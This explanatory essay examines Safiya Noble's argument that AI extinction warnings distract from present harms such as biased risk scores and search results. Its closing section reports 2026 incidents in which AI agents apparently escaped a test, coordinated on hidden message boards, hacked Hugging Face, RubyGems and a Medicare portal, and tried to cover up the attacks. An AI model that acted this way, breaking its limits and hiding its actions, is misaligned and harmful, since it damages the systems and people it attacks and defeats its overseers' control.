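# Safiya Umoja Noble's argument that warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms

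## Noble's research and the 2023 warnings

According to the distraction claim, warnings about AI wiping out humanity draw attention and regulation away from the damage that AI systems already do. Safiya Umoja Noble, an internet studies scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was among the critics who responded to the 2023 warnings by pointing to that damage.

The warnings reached the public mainly through two short documents. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In May, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement and parts of the letter concerned existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. By then, Noble had spent more than a decade studying present harms, the damage that deployed systems do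 now, such as discriminatory predictions and wrongful arrests.

### From advertising to search engines

Noble studied sociology at California State University, Fresno, and then worked for more than a decade in advertising and marketing. She moved to library and information science, the study of how people organise and find knowledge, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She earned a master's degree there in 2009 and a doctorate in 2012, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Safiya Noble*. On the podcast My Robot Teacher, Noble said that bringing Black feminism and sociological theory to the study of technical systems had been "anomalous" in an information school. She joined UCLA in 2014 and won a MacArthur fellowship in 2021. UCLA's *Safiya U. Noble* lists an endowed chair in social sciences and a research centre on race and digital justice, which she founded in 2022.

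Noble's best-known work began when she typed "Black girls" into Google and the top result was a pornographic website. She dates that first search to 2010 in Social Science Bites' *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), an interview with the podcast's host, David Edmonds, though other accounts say 2011. For a more formal study, she combined US Census racial and ethnic categories with gender categories and ran dozens of searches. The results presented Black, Latina and Asian girls almost exclusively as pornography or sexual commodities. This research became her 2012 dissertation and then her book, *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018).

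Noble argues in the book that a commercial search engine ranks pages to serve particular interests, chiefly those of advertisers and anyone else who can pay to be seen, while its users assume the ranking reflects neutral relevance. Google's early ranking treated a link from one site to another as an endorsement. An industry called search engine optimisation then grew up around the ranking, with companies buying keywords and reworking their pages so that the algorithm puts them first. The pornography industry had money to spend on the words "Black girls" that Black girls themselves lacked. In Noble's account, the firms that pay Google are its customers and the people who type queries are only its users, and Google favours the customers when the two want different things.

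Noble tends not to distinguish between buying an advertisement and optimising a page, which are separate ways to reach the top of the screen. Her argument still holds, since both favour whoever has money. She also told Edmonds that she has little interest in whether Google's programmers intended these outcomes, because the outcomes themselves are a better place to start fixing things.

Noble answers the possible objection that her search results only reflected her own browsing history by citing a study by Matthew Fuller and colleagues, who compared thousands of people's searches and found that most people got the same results in a different order. Her searches alone can't measure how the results affected the people who saw them, so for evidence of harm she relies on research into mass media, which she says links exposure to racist and sexist stereotypes with reduced empathy. She also cites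 scholars such as Oscar Gandy and Herman Gray to argue that constant exposure to racist stereotypes affects the politics of who gets resources.

Google has since changed those results, and a search for "Black girls" already looked different by the time the book came out. Noble credits critics like herself for the change. She complains that companies fix by hand whatever someone has exposed but leave the underlying advertising business unchanged.

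### From ranking people to predicting them

Noble told Wakelee-Lynch in *The Questions For AI*, in late 2025, that *Algorithms of Oppression* begins by calling AI a major human rights issue of the 21st century. She is referring in large part to predictive analytics, software that uses past data to score people or forecast what they will do.

In a July 2023 NPR interview, which WYSO published as *How AI could perpetuate racism, sexism and other biases in society*, Noble explained how software that predicts reoffending discriminates. If police patrol one ZIP code much more heavily than another, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests go into the records. The software uses these records and gives someone from that ZIP code a higher risk score. A court that sees the score may then refuse bail or pass a harsher sentence. Noble compared South Central Los Angeles, where she lives, with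 Beverly Hills. She said that a high score produced this way "has nothing to do with you" and comes from the history of racism in American policing.

Her evidence was research published in 2016 by the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. They studied COMPAS, a risk-scoring product that Northpointe sold to courts and prisons. COMPAS fits Noble's account only loosely. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores came from 137 questions, none of them about race, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The questions that ProPublica printed concern a defendant's family, friends and attitudes, and Northpointe kept its calculations secret, so outsiders could not confirm that the score used neighbourhood arrest counts.

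Heavy policing can still affect a person's score indirectly, by lengthening their arrest record. It also affects the measure used to check the scores, because ProPublica, following Northpointe's own guide, counted people as reoffenders when police arrested them again within two years. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan conceded that it is hard to build a score without items that correlate with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy falls if they are left out.

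Noble's description of the findings is a bigger problem. She told NPR that Black defendants were "more than four times likely to be sentenced" to harsh punishment, by comparison with white violent offenders, who were much likelier to get bail. ProPublica did not measure sentences or bail decisions. It obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked how often the scores turned out wrong. These are the main error rates from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, where "reoffended" means a new arrest within two years:

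| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but scored medium or high | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Did not reoffend, but scored high | 16% | 5% |
| Reoffended, but scored low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The first row shows the famous gap, which is a little under twofold. Counting only the top band of scores makes it about threefold, the widest racial gap in the analysis. When ProPublica controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. So "four times" overstates the disparity, and "sentenced" is wrong because the disparity was not in sentencing.

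Individual cases offer some support for the link from scores to punishment. Broward County used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release, but in Wisconsin, Judge James Babler rejected a plea deal after seeing Paul Zilly's scores. The deal would have meant a year in county jail for stealing a lawnmower and some tools, and Babler gave him two years in state prison instead. He later cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without COMPAS. The case is good evidence that a score can change a sentence, but not of how often scores do so or by how much for each race.

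Northpointe rejected ProPublica's reading altogether. Its case rests on the last row of the table: a medium or high score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race. The company argued that unequal error rates follow naturally when an unbiased score meets groups with different rearrest rates. The arithmetic bears this out to a large extent. For any group,

false positive rate = (share of reoffenders flagged) × (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong flags ÷ right flags).

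In ProPublica's data, the middle term is about 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had caught the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags had been right equally often, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

In its reply to the company, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who thought both readings could be right, since the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The dispute is about which kind of error should be equal. Noble's point about policing is also relevant because Northpointe takes the difference in arrest rates as given. If uneven policing produced part of that difference, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still reproduce the effects of that policing.

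*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its cut-off dates wrongly and included too many reoffenders in its data. This produced a reoffending rate of 45.1 percent, when the correct figure was 36.2 percent. The correction changes how often a high score proved right but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main disparity ProPublica reported remains.

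Noble names other harms more briefly, including discrimination in lending. She told Wakelee-Lynch that before the 2008 mortgage crisis, financial firms ran models that steered subprime loans towards Black borrowers. No one had to look for these borrowers by race, she said, because redlining and other past discrimination had already shaped the data.

Noble discussed university admissions in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI*, a July 2023 conversation with the former Pinterest manager Ifeoma Ozoma and the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru. She described universities using software to predict which students will succeed, and said she would have failed such a model herself because she had worked thirty hours a week as an undergraduate. She did not name a university or a product.

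In the same conversation, she compared the AI industry's outsourcing of data work to the fashion industry's use of contractors. They were discussing workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour making ChatGPT's output less toxic. According to the host, OpenAI said it had chosen the contractor for its safety standards and had since stopped using it.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

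OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, and the press reported on it a week later. The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute, a nonprofit. Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures on 29 March, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*) and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. The count has since passed 31,000.

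The pause letter mainly called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If they would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols that outside auditors would enforce. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

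The letter raised a wider mix of concerns than its reputation suggests. It first asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, then whether they should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The research it cited included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru still rejected the letter, and Noble, in the Bloomberg conversation with her, interpreted it as a ploy by companies that had fallen behind.

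The proposed pause was narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it would not stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market, so a county that scored defendants with COMPAS could have continued to do so.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May 2023. Its full text is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

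The letter made news because of who signed it. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and both signed. So did the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the total at more than 350. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted on the day of release that neither Musk, Wozniak nor anyone from Meta had signed.

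Altman had criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The new text avoided that criticism by not calling for a pause or any other policy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended its brevity, saying that people object to small details and lose the main message. He hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about policy. Meyer suspected that the vagueness attracted the company heads because they could advertise the power of their technology without limiting their own options.

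The sentence itself mentions no harm that AI was already doing, but the Center for AI Safety's accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the damage people were already feeling. In it, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate risks that governments had to deal with at the same time.

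## What Noble has said and signed since 2023

On 8 May 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, Noble signed an open letter that applies the word "existential" to threats against the lives and standing of particular groups. She has said little about the two warnings herself. She criticised the pause letter in a joint interview that summer, and she seems to have no published comment on the extinction statement. Much of the criticism of extinction warnings that appears beside her name came from colleagues and reporters.

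### The pause letter as a way to catch up

Noble gave her view of the pause letter in the conversation that Bloomberg released as a podcast on 28 July 2023. When the host, Emily Chang, asked her three guests about the letter, Gebru answered first and at greater length, contrasting its science fiction with people who lose mortgages and medical care today. Noble then said that the letter's backers present AI as magic and are "doing that as a tactic so they can catch up because they're behind". The automatic transcript also includes the line "slow down so we can catch up", but it runs that line into Chang's next question, so it is less certain that Noble said it.

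The guests must have spoken after mid-April, because Gebru mentions TruthGPT, a chatbot that Musk announced that month. They may well have spoken before the extinction statement came out, so Noble's silence about it in this interview isn't evidence of her view of it.

Her explanation seems plausible. The pause would have held back OpenAI, which already had GPT-4, while its competitors worked to reach the same level. Musk, the best example, incorporated his AI company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023, the month of the letter, and announced it in July.

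The explanation fits many other signatories badly. Neither Bengio nor Harari, for example, was developing a rival chatbot. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) offer some direct evidence about motives in *Why They're Worried*. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they sent 143 emails to early signatories asking about the letter. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people.

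Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Most wanted regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. This is awkward for Noble, because people who expected no pause could hardly have been planning to use it to catch up.

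The signatories' worries also overlapped with Noble's. Struckman and Kupiec group these worries under headings including misinformation, job displacement, concentration of power and "AI colonialism". A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe.

The sample is weak. Only about a quarter of the emails led to a contribution, and Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias". The interviewees approved how the paper presented them, and people rarely volunteer that they signed something for commercial advantage. So the interviews can't rule out that some backers wanted time to catch up, but they make it hard to believe that most people signed for that reason.

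Noble's explanation fits the extinction statement even less well. The heads of the leading laboratories who signed it were not behind, and it included no request to slow down. Someone's motive for giving a warning also doesn't determine whether the warning is correct. Musk could have wanted time to catch up and still have been right that the laboratories were moving too fast.

### Companies that adopt their critics' language

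Noble made a better argument later in the same conversation, when Chang pointed out that Altman, Musk and other technology leaders say they care about the same issues as her guests. Noble disagreed, saying that these leaders "have adopted the language" of their critics and then put themselves in charge of solving the problems the critics had raised. She recalled hearing that Google was forming an ethical AI team and wondering whether someone was playing a joke on her.

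Readers can assess this argument without knowing anyone's motives by looking at who investigates a company's products, who pays the investigators and what happens when they find something. Gebru co-led that Google team until late 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google says she resigned, but either way it had the power to decide whether critics on its staff could publish.

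Noble also told Chang that there are "a lot of types of AI that should be abolished", though she didn't list them, and that she was not convinced AI could be used for good. She described software meant to predict the next mass shooter, which she attributed to a Trump administration plan, as snake oil. She worried that police could use data from a period-tracking app against someone they suspected of planning an abortion. She said university admissions software is "not part of the doomsday machine", but that parents who will never appear in a police database still care whether their children get into college.

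The "doomsday machine" line is about as close as Noble came in that interview to contrasting extinction with present harms, and she didn't dismiss people's fears. When Chang asked what frightened people should know, the first answer was that they are "not wrong". The transcript doesn't make clear who said this, but Noble went on to explain what she thought people stood to lose. She described students who skip the learning that comes with writing, and chatbot answers that look good enough to anyone who isn't an expert. Near the end she warned of global inequality that would be "very hard to come back from". Noble shares the sense that AI could do large and lasting damage, and expects most of it to come through institutions that people already depend on.

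### Who said what in *Rolling Stone*

In August 2023, Rolling Stone India republished *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* from the magazine's American edition. The article profiles Noble, Gebru, the facial-recognition researcher Joy Buolamwini, Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, and Seeta Peña Gangadharan of the London School of Economics. A quick reader could mistake it for a joint attack by all five on the people it labels "AI Doomers".

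Noble is quoted on Google, her search for "Black girls" and Gebru's dismissal. She says she was "suspicious" when Google announced its ethics team, because YouTube, which Google owns, had been the slowest large platform to act against extremist content. She says her friendship with Gebru began when she messaged her on the night Gebru lost her job. Noble now sits on the advisory committee of Gebru's research institute, so the two are allies as well as independent scholars.

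She also sets out a theory about Google Books, the project that scanned library collections. Noble watched the scanners arrive as a doctoral student and suspected that Google wanted the text for other purposes. She thinks the text may later have helped to train Bard, the chatbot Google launched in 2023. Google told the magazine that its generative models train on data from the open web, which doesn't quite address her theory. The company's technical report on the model behind Bard does list books among the training data. This is consistent with her theory but doesn't show that the books came from the library scans.

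In the article, Chowdhury says "Doomers" rarely face structural inequality themselves, and the reporter adds that they stand to make a fortune from AI. The reporter closes by attributing to all five women the message that AI is not magic, language models will never be sentient, and the problems are already here. The article does not quote Noble saying any of this.

In *How does a computer discriminate?*, an episode of NPR's Code Switch released on 8 November 2023, Noble said that Hollywood and the technology industry had created the public's picture of AI. She distinguished the "Terminator" kind, killer robots with their own agenda, from narrow AI such as phone apps, which is what most people use. She called AI "deeply unintelligent". She said that a chatbot's humanlike answers seduce people into believing in a superintelligence, and she considered that belief dangerous in itself.

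This is the closest Noble came in 2023 to answering the substance of the extinction warnings, but she was answering the version seen in films. The Future of Life Institute, in a passage that Struckman and Kupiec quote, had already said that the danger lay in AI's competence, whatever its feelings or intentions. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal very effectively can be dangerous without being conscious or hating anyone, so denying that chatbots are sentient doesn't address the worry.

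Her doubts about competence are more relevant. She told Code Switch that she asked ChatGPT for a syllabus in her own field during its first week, and it invented almost all the citations. She also mentioned studies in which more than half of its answers were wrong or made up. Two years later, she told Wakelee-Lynch that language models were a little more than 50 percent reliable. She named no study either time, and a percentage like that means little unless we know which model was tested and on what questions. We also can't infer from the error rate of one year's chatbot what a later system will be able to do, which is what worried the people who signed the extinction statement.

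### Why technology leaders ask for regulation

Noble gave a different account of the industry's warnings in the autumn of 2023, when Jean Merl profiled her in *AI Arrives* (2023), from UCLA's public affairs magazine Blueprint. She told Merl that technology leaders were calling for regulation "because they know their systems can be dangerous" and didn't know how to fix them. She said they were looking to Congress to solve the problem.

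This is hard to reconcile with what she had told Chang in the Bloomberg interview, where she described the talk of danger as a tactic and said companies took charge of solutions to keep control. In the profile, she describes company leaders as sincerely worried and wanting someone else to take over.

The two remarks can be reconciled. She may have had different people in mind, since she was speaking to Chang about the pause letter and to Merl about leaders who wanted regulation. She may also have meant different dangers. The profile covers racism and sexism in software and never mentions extinction, although another article in the same issue, about her UCLA colleague Sarah T. Roberts, discusses the extinction statement. A company head can also believe that a product is dangerous while hoping that the rules will hurt competitors more.

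Noble didn't trust the companies any more than before. She welcomed some of their efforts to regulate themselves but said that leaving regulation to them felt "a little bit like the fox guarding the henhouse". She also says in the profile that the industry's leaders know their systems can be dangerous, so citing her for the view that their warnings are insincere would be incomplete without it.

### What Noble wants from the law

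Noble has said far more about remedies than about the warnings. In July 2023 she told NPR (2023) that companies shouldn't be able to release harmful products and leave the public to discover the damage and try to recall the products. She wanted a human and civil rights framework for evaluating the technology, and she said keeping harmful products off the market would be "a very powerful start".

The pause letter rests on a similar principle. It asked laboratories to develop powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. Both proposals put the burden of proof on the developer, but the letter would apply it before training and Noble before sale. Her rule would cover a lending model or a court's risk score, which the pause did not cover. It would do little about a powerful system that a laboratory trains and runs only for itself.

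A check before release also needs a standard, and Noble has since made one harder to set. On My Robot Teacher in late 2025, she said that if she could rewrite parts of *Algorithms of Oppression* she would be more explicit that "we cannot de-bias technology". People make every system in some context and for some purpose, so in her view the useful question is what it is biased towards. An assessor who accepts this can't certify a product as unbiased. They would have to choose, for instance, which kinds of error to equalise, as in the dispute over COMPAS. Noble doesn't specify in her interviews who would make that choice for each product.

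Noble wants companies to be liable for harm that happens anyway. She gave Bloomberg the example of someone who can't get a job because Google's results contain false information about them. At present that person can file a takedown request, which joins hundreds of thousands of others. Noble wants people to have a right to sue, judges who understand the technology, and intermediary bodies where they can report a faulty product. She thinks fines are too small to matter to these companies, and that few people would want to be chief executive if they were personally liable. On Code Switch she compared the companies to Exxon, which has to clean up after an oil spill. The pause letter also asked for liability, so she and its backers wanted much the same thing on this point.

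She also wants new civil rights law. Her parents came of age before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and she told NPR that its absence shaped what they could do with their lives. She wants digital rights to cover groups as well as individuals. She admires Māori proposals that treat the earth as a stakeholder and require proof that a technology will do no harm for seven generations.

The seven-generations test covers most of two centuries, so Noble is concerned with the future as well as the present. Her own example is electronic waste. She spent a summer in Accra, Ghana, where discarded goods from the West have turned a wetland into a toxic dump. But anyone who believed that AI might cause human extinction could apply the same test and reach the pause letter's conclusion. Noble and the letter's backers disagree more about what is likely to happen in the future than about how much the future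 matters.

Noble's clearest call for a ban is on data brokering, which means collecting information about people from many sources, combining it and selling it. In Blueprint, she also calls for regulation of predictive analytics. Merl points out that the US Constitution often protects racist speech, which is an obstacle to removing racism from algorithms by regulation, but that the law forbids refusing someone a loan, a flat or a job because of race. Rules for lending and hiring software should therefore be easier to defend in court than rules about what a search engine or chatbot displays. This is awkward for Noble, whose best-known research is about search results.

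### From scoring systems to chatbots

In 2023, Noble told Chang that she lost sleep over the data that companies collect about people and the predictions that then close off their opportunities. By late 2025, chatbots had become her main concern. In an interview tied to a lecture on 1 December, she told Wakelee-Lynch that they were "some of the most dangerous products that we have in the marketplace right now". At their worst, she said, they flatter users, encourage children and vulnerable people to harm themselves, and damage relationships. She wanted "an incredible amount" of regulation.

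But she no longer seemed to be waiting for Congress. When Wakelee-Lynch asked whether protections would come through voting and legislatures, she talked about lawsuits against OpenAI and Character AI, parents who keep their children off screens, and workers who might demand that their pension funds sell technology shares. She had already suggested in 2023 that workers look at where their pensions were invested, but the idea had become a larger part of her answer.

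She has also conceded a little about what AI can do. On My Robot Teacher, the co-host Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician, brought up AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. Noble said "there might be some ways" to apply such technology, but asked how it would lead to healthcare for everyone. She compared such projects to the Manhattan Project, where, she said, scientists did remarkable work and took no responsibility for what followed.

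The extinction statement also compares AI to nuclear war, but Noble draws a different lesson from the comparison, about who is responsible for the consequences of research. People fear nuclear weapons because they work, so the comparison fits awkwardly with her 2023 description of AI as a "smoke-and-mirrors" fantasy.

Noble spoke again on 14 May 2026, on an online panel at Stanford announced in the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to the institute's account of the panel, *Gender, Power, and AI*, she said that AI is particularly helpful for coding, and that people who code, mostly men, therefore overrate its usefulness elsewhere. "What is the point of any of it?" she asked about AI's uses beyond coding. She worried about cognitive and social harms, including young people's dependence on technology and "digital dementia" in older users.

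According to *Gender, Power and AI*, by a blogger who attended (flotisserie, 2026), Noble's main argument was that the governance debate had become too high-level and universal, while AI systems were seriously affecting particular people every day. Her examples were the use of AI in redrawing electoral districts in Louisiana and Indiana. She called for much more long-term social science research and said that philanthropists were withdrawing from feminist work just when it was needed.

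This comes closer to the distraction claim than anything else attributed to Noble herself. But it is a paraphrase, and neither account of the panel mentions extinction. A debate can be too high-level in other ways, such as when companies publish broad ethical principles that no one can enforce. The complaint is also milder than the distraction claim, because it doesn't include the accusation that anyone raised the larger questions to avoid the smaller ones.

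On 9 September 2026, during a new round of warnings about AI, Noble was the guest on *Is A.I. Going to Murder Us?*, a podcast episode by the writer Michael Harriot (Harriot, 2026). The same day, PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) covered Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, who had written that the industry understood the potential risks and was pressing ahead anyway.

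Harriot's episode is for paying subscribers, and its public description doesn't quote Noble. The description raises the question of whether AI is a bigger threat than capitalism, white supremacy or authoritarianism and says that, according to her, "we might not have to choose". That would fit her long-standing view that AI does its damage through existing inequalities. But the wording is the podcast's, and it doesn't show whether she thinks AI could wipe out humanity.

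## Which threats count as existential, and who decides

On 2 May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton warned on CNN that AI might one day take control from people. The host, Jake Tapper, asked whether he wished he had done more to support earlier whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that it is easier to speak up after leaving a company. He added that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over (CNN, 2023, rush transcript).

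Noble, Gebru and 14 others responded six days later with Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). The signers were women and non-binary people of the "global majority", a term for people of African, Asian, Latin American, Indigenous and mixed descent, who make up most of the world's population. They included campaigners and journalists from Pakistan, Myanmar and Azerbaijan. The extinction statement did not appear until three weeks after the letter, so the letter is a response to Hinton and the coverage he received.

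The signers make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. They say that wealthy white men shouldn't be the only people who decide what counts as an existential threat, that technology has always been such a threat to marginalised groups, and that they themselves discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction".

### Whom journalists and governments consult

The signers complained that technology executives and their publicists had long defined press coverage of the risks. Hinton got front-page attention and requests for meetings within days, while people who had warned about AI for years remained marginalized. Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), the press release for the letter, also cited a White House meeting the week before with the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

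The letter doesn't include a count of who gets quoted or invited, but later events offer some support. Governments and companies met in Britain that November for a summit on AI safety. In CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), some of the few campaigners who attended complained that there were so few of them. They warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts could concentrate its power and produce rules that didn't fit the problem. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, signed the communique. The exclusion wasn't total, since President Biden had invited Buolamwini to a closed-door discussion of AI that summer. There she raised the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police detained in 2020 after a false facial-recognition match.

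If the complaint is right, the amount of coverage a danger gets is poor evidence of how serious it is. Governments also miss information, because the head of an AI laboratory is unlikely to know much about the lie-detection software that the European border agency uses on refugees, which Meron Estefanos, a refugee advocate, studies at Gebru's institute. Interviewing more people could improve the debate, but the complaint doesn't show that Hinton was wrong about machines taking over.

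The relevant expertise also depends on the question. Most of the signers work on digital rights, journalism or policy, which qualifies them to discuss what deployed systems do to people more than what future systems will be able to do. Hinton has the opposite problem. He told Tapper that he was "not an expert on how to do regulation", then said that technology companies were the most likely to see how to keep AI under control. The signers have good reason to object to that last remark, and someone can believe Hinton about the danger without wanting Google to be in charge of managing it.

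Part of the anger was about Hinton's conduct. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he hadn't spoken up when Google forced Gebru out. Hinton later told Rolling Stone India that he'd had no interactions with Gebru at Google, and that he stayed silent because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. His silence may have been a failure of solidarity, but it doesn't affect whether his warning is correct.

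### Two meanings of "existential"

An existential threat usually means a threat to the survival and future of humanity as a whole, a definition that Kasirzadeh (2024) takes from the philosopher Toby Ord in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The signers use "existential" much more widely, to cover refugees losing the right to asylum and biased software shutting people out of financial services. They also say technology has always posed an existential threat to marginalised communities because it has repeatedly helped to keep them in an inferior position.

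These are different kinds of damage. A refugee sent back to a country that persecutes them may die. Losing access to a bank can wreck someone's life but usually doesn't end it, and a group with inferior standing still exists. "Always" is also too strong, and it seems inconsistent with the end of the letter, where the signers say they have devoted their lives to making digital technology a force for justice.

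The signers could have used a better example from Myanmar, where one of them, Htaike Htaike Aung, works on digital rights. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had helped spread hatred there of the Rohingya, a minority whom the army killed and drove out in huge numbers. The usual definition of existential catastrophe wouldn't include the destruction of a whole people if humanity survived. It's reasonable to object to a vocabulary that ranks dangers this way.

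The letter's objection doesn't refute Hinton, because the signers use "existential" in a different sense than he does, and both sides can be right. A discriminatory lending model isn't an existential threat in Hinton's sense, though it may be one in the signers' sense, which he never denied.

Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Musk whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. She said he answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human and AI could. His test is even stricter than Ord's, which also counts a permanent collapse that some people survive.

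When Rolling Stone asked Hinton whether he stood by his remark, he said that digital intelligence replacing us was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". He added that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

Whether Hinton is right depends partly on what "threat" means. Kasirzadeh points out that researchers use "risk" for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its consequences. Extinction is clearly the larger event, since it would also kill everyone the signers are worried about, but present harms are more probable because they are already happening. If probability is multiplied by consequences, even a small chance of extinction counts for a great deal. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths. But the one in a thousand is invented.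 Hinton gave no probability to CNN or Rolling Stone, and no one can check such a figure the way ProPublica checked the COMPAS scores.

Kasirzadeh also offers a way to connect present harms with existential risk, and cites Hinton's remark about Gebru as an example of people separating them. In what she calls decisive existential risk, a superintelligent system causes one abrupt catastrophe. In accumulative existential risk, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

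Her illustration is set in 2040, when manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, job losses and violations of rights have already worn down trust and institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the scenario is powerful enough to cause all this.

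Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19 from one region to the whole world. The example shows how quickly a crisis can spread but not that the damage would be permanent, and it is an awkward choice because the world recovered from that pandemic reasonably well.

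Her argument gives the signers some of what they want. If she is right, governments that ignore surveillance and manipulation may be ignoring part of what could lead to catastrophe, and it makes little sense to treat the study of these harms as a minor specialty. She recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors for accumulating damage.

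But both of her types concern humanity as a whole, so she doesn't adopt the letter's meaning of "existential". Her approach could even work against the signers. It gives extra importance to harms that destabilize society, and a government can oppress a small, powerless minority for decades without destabilizing it. The signers think that oppression matters anyway. They would have a stronger argument if they said so directly than if they argued that it is existential.

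### Science fiction and the incidents of 2026

The signers wrote that others treated their concerns as negligible because they discussed real dangers "and not science fiction". They didn't say exactly what the science fiction was, but they most likely meant Hinton's warning. Later that month, he told NPR's Allyn (2023) that "This isn't just a science fiction problem". Allyn explained that Hinton had in mind things like disinformation campaigns during elections, not a robot invasion of the White House. Hinton had also told Tapper that a smarter system would manipulate people and get around the restrictions they put on it.

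The part about getting around restrictions was mostly a prediction in 2023, but by the summer of 2026 it had happened. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in independent researchers, who found that about 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents had built secret message boards, where they planned the attack and then tried to cover it up.

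Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own agents. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also hit RubyGems, a code repository that programmers across the industry rely on. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

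One of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government didn't find out until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor and the incident as "completely unacceptable".

The agents broke out of their test, worked together and hid what they were doing. That counts against the 2023 letter's contrast, and it's now wrong to call the loss of control over AI systems science fiction.

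The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. People discovered what the agents had done, partly because the agents left tens of thousands of messages describing it. Futrelle says the agents didn't show superhuman intelligence. To cause extinction, a group of agents would have to keep running after people tried to shut it down, gain some means of killing billions of people, and have a goal that led it to do so. None of the incidents demonstrated all three conditions, or came close to testing them.

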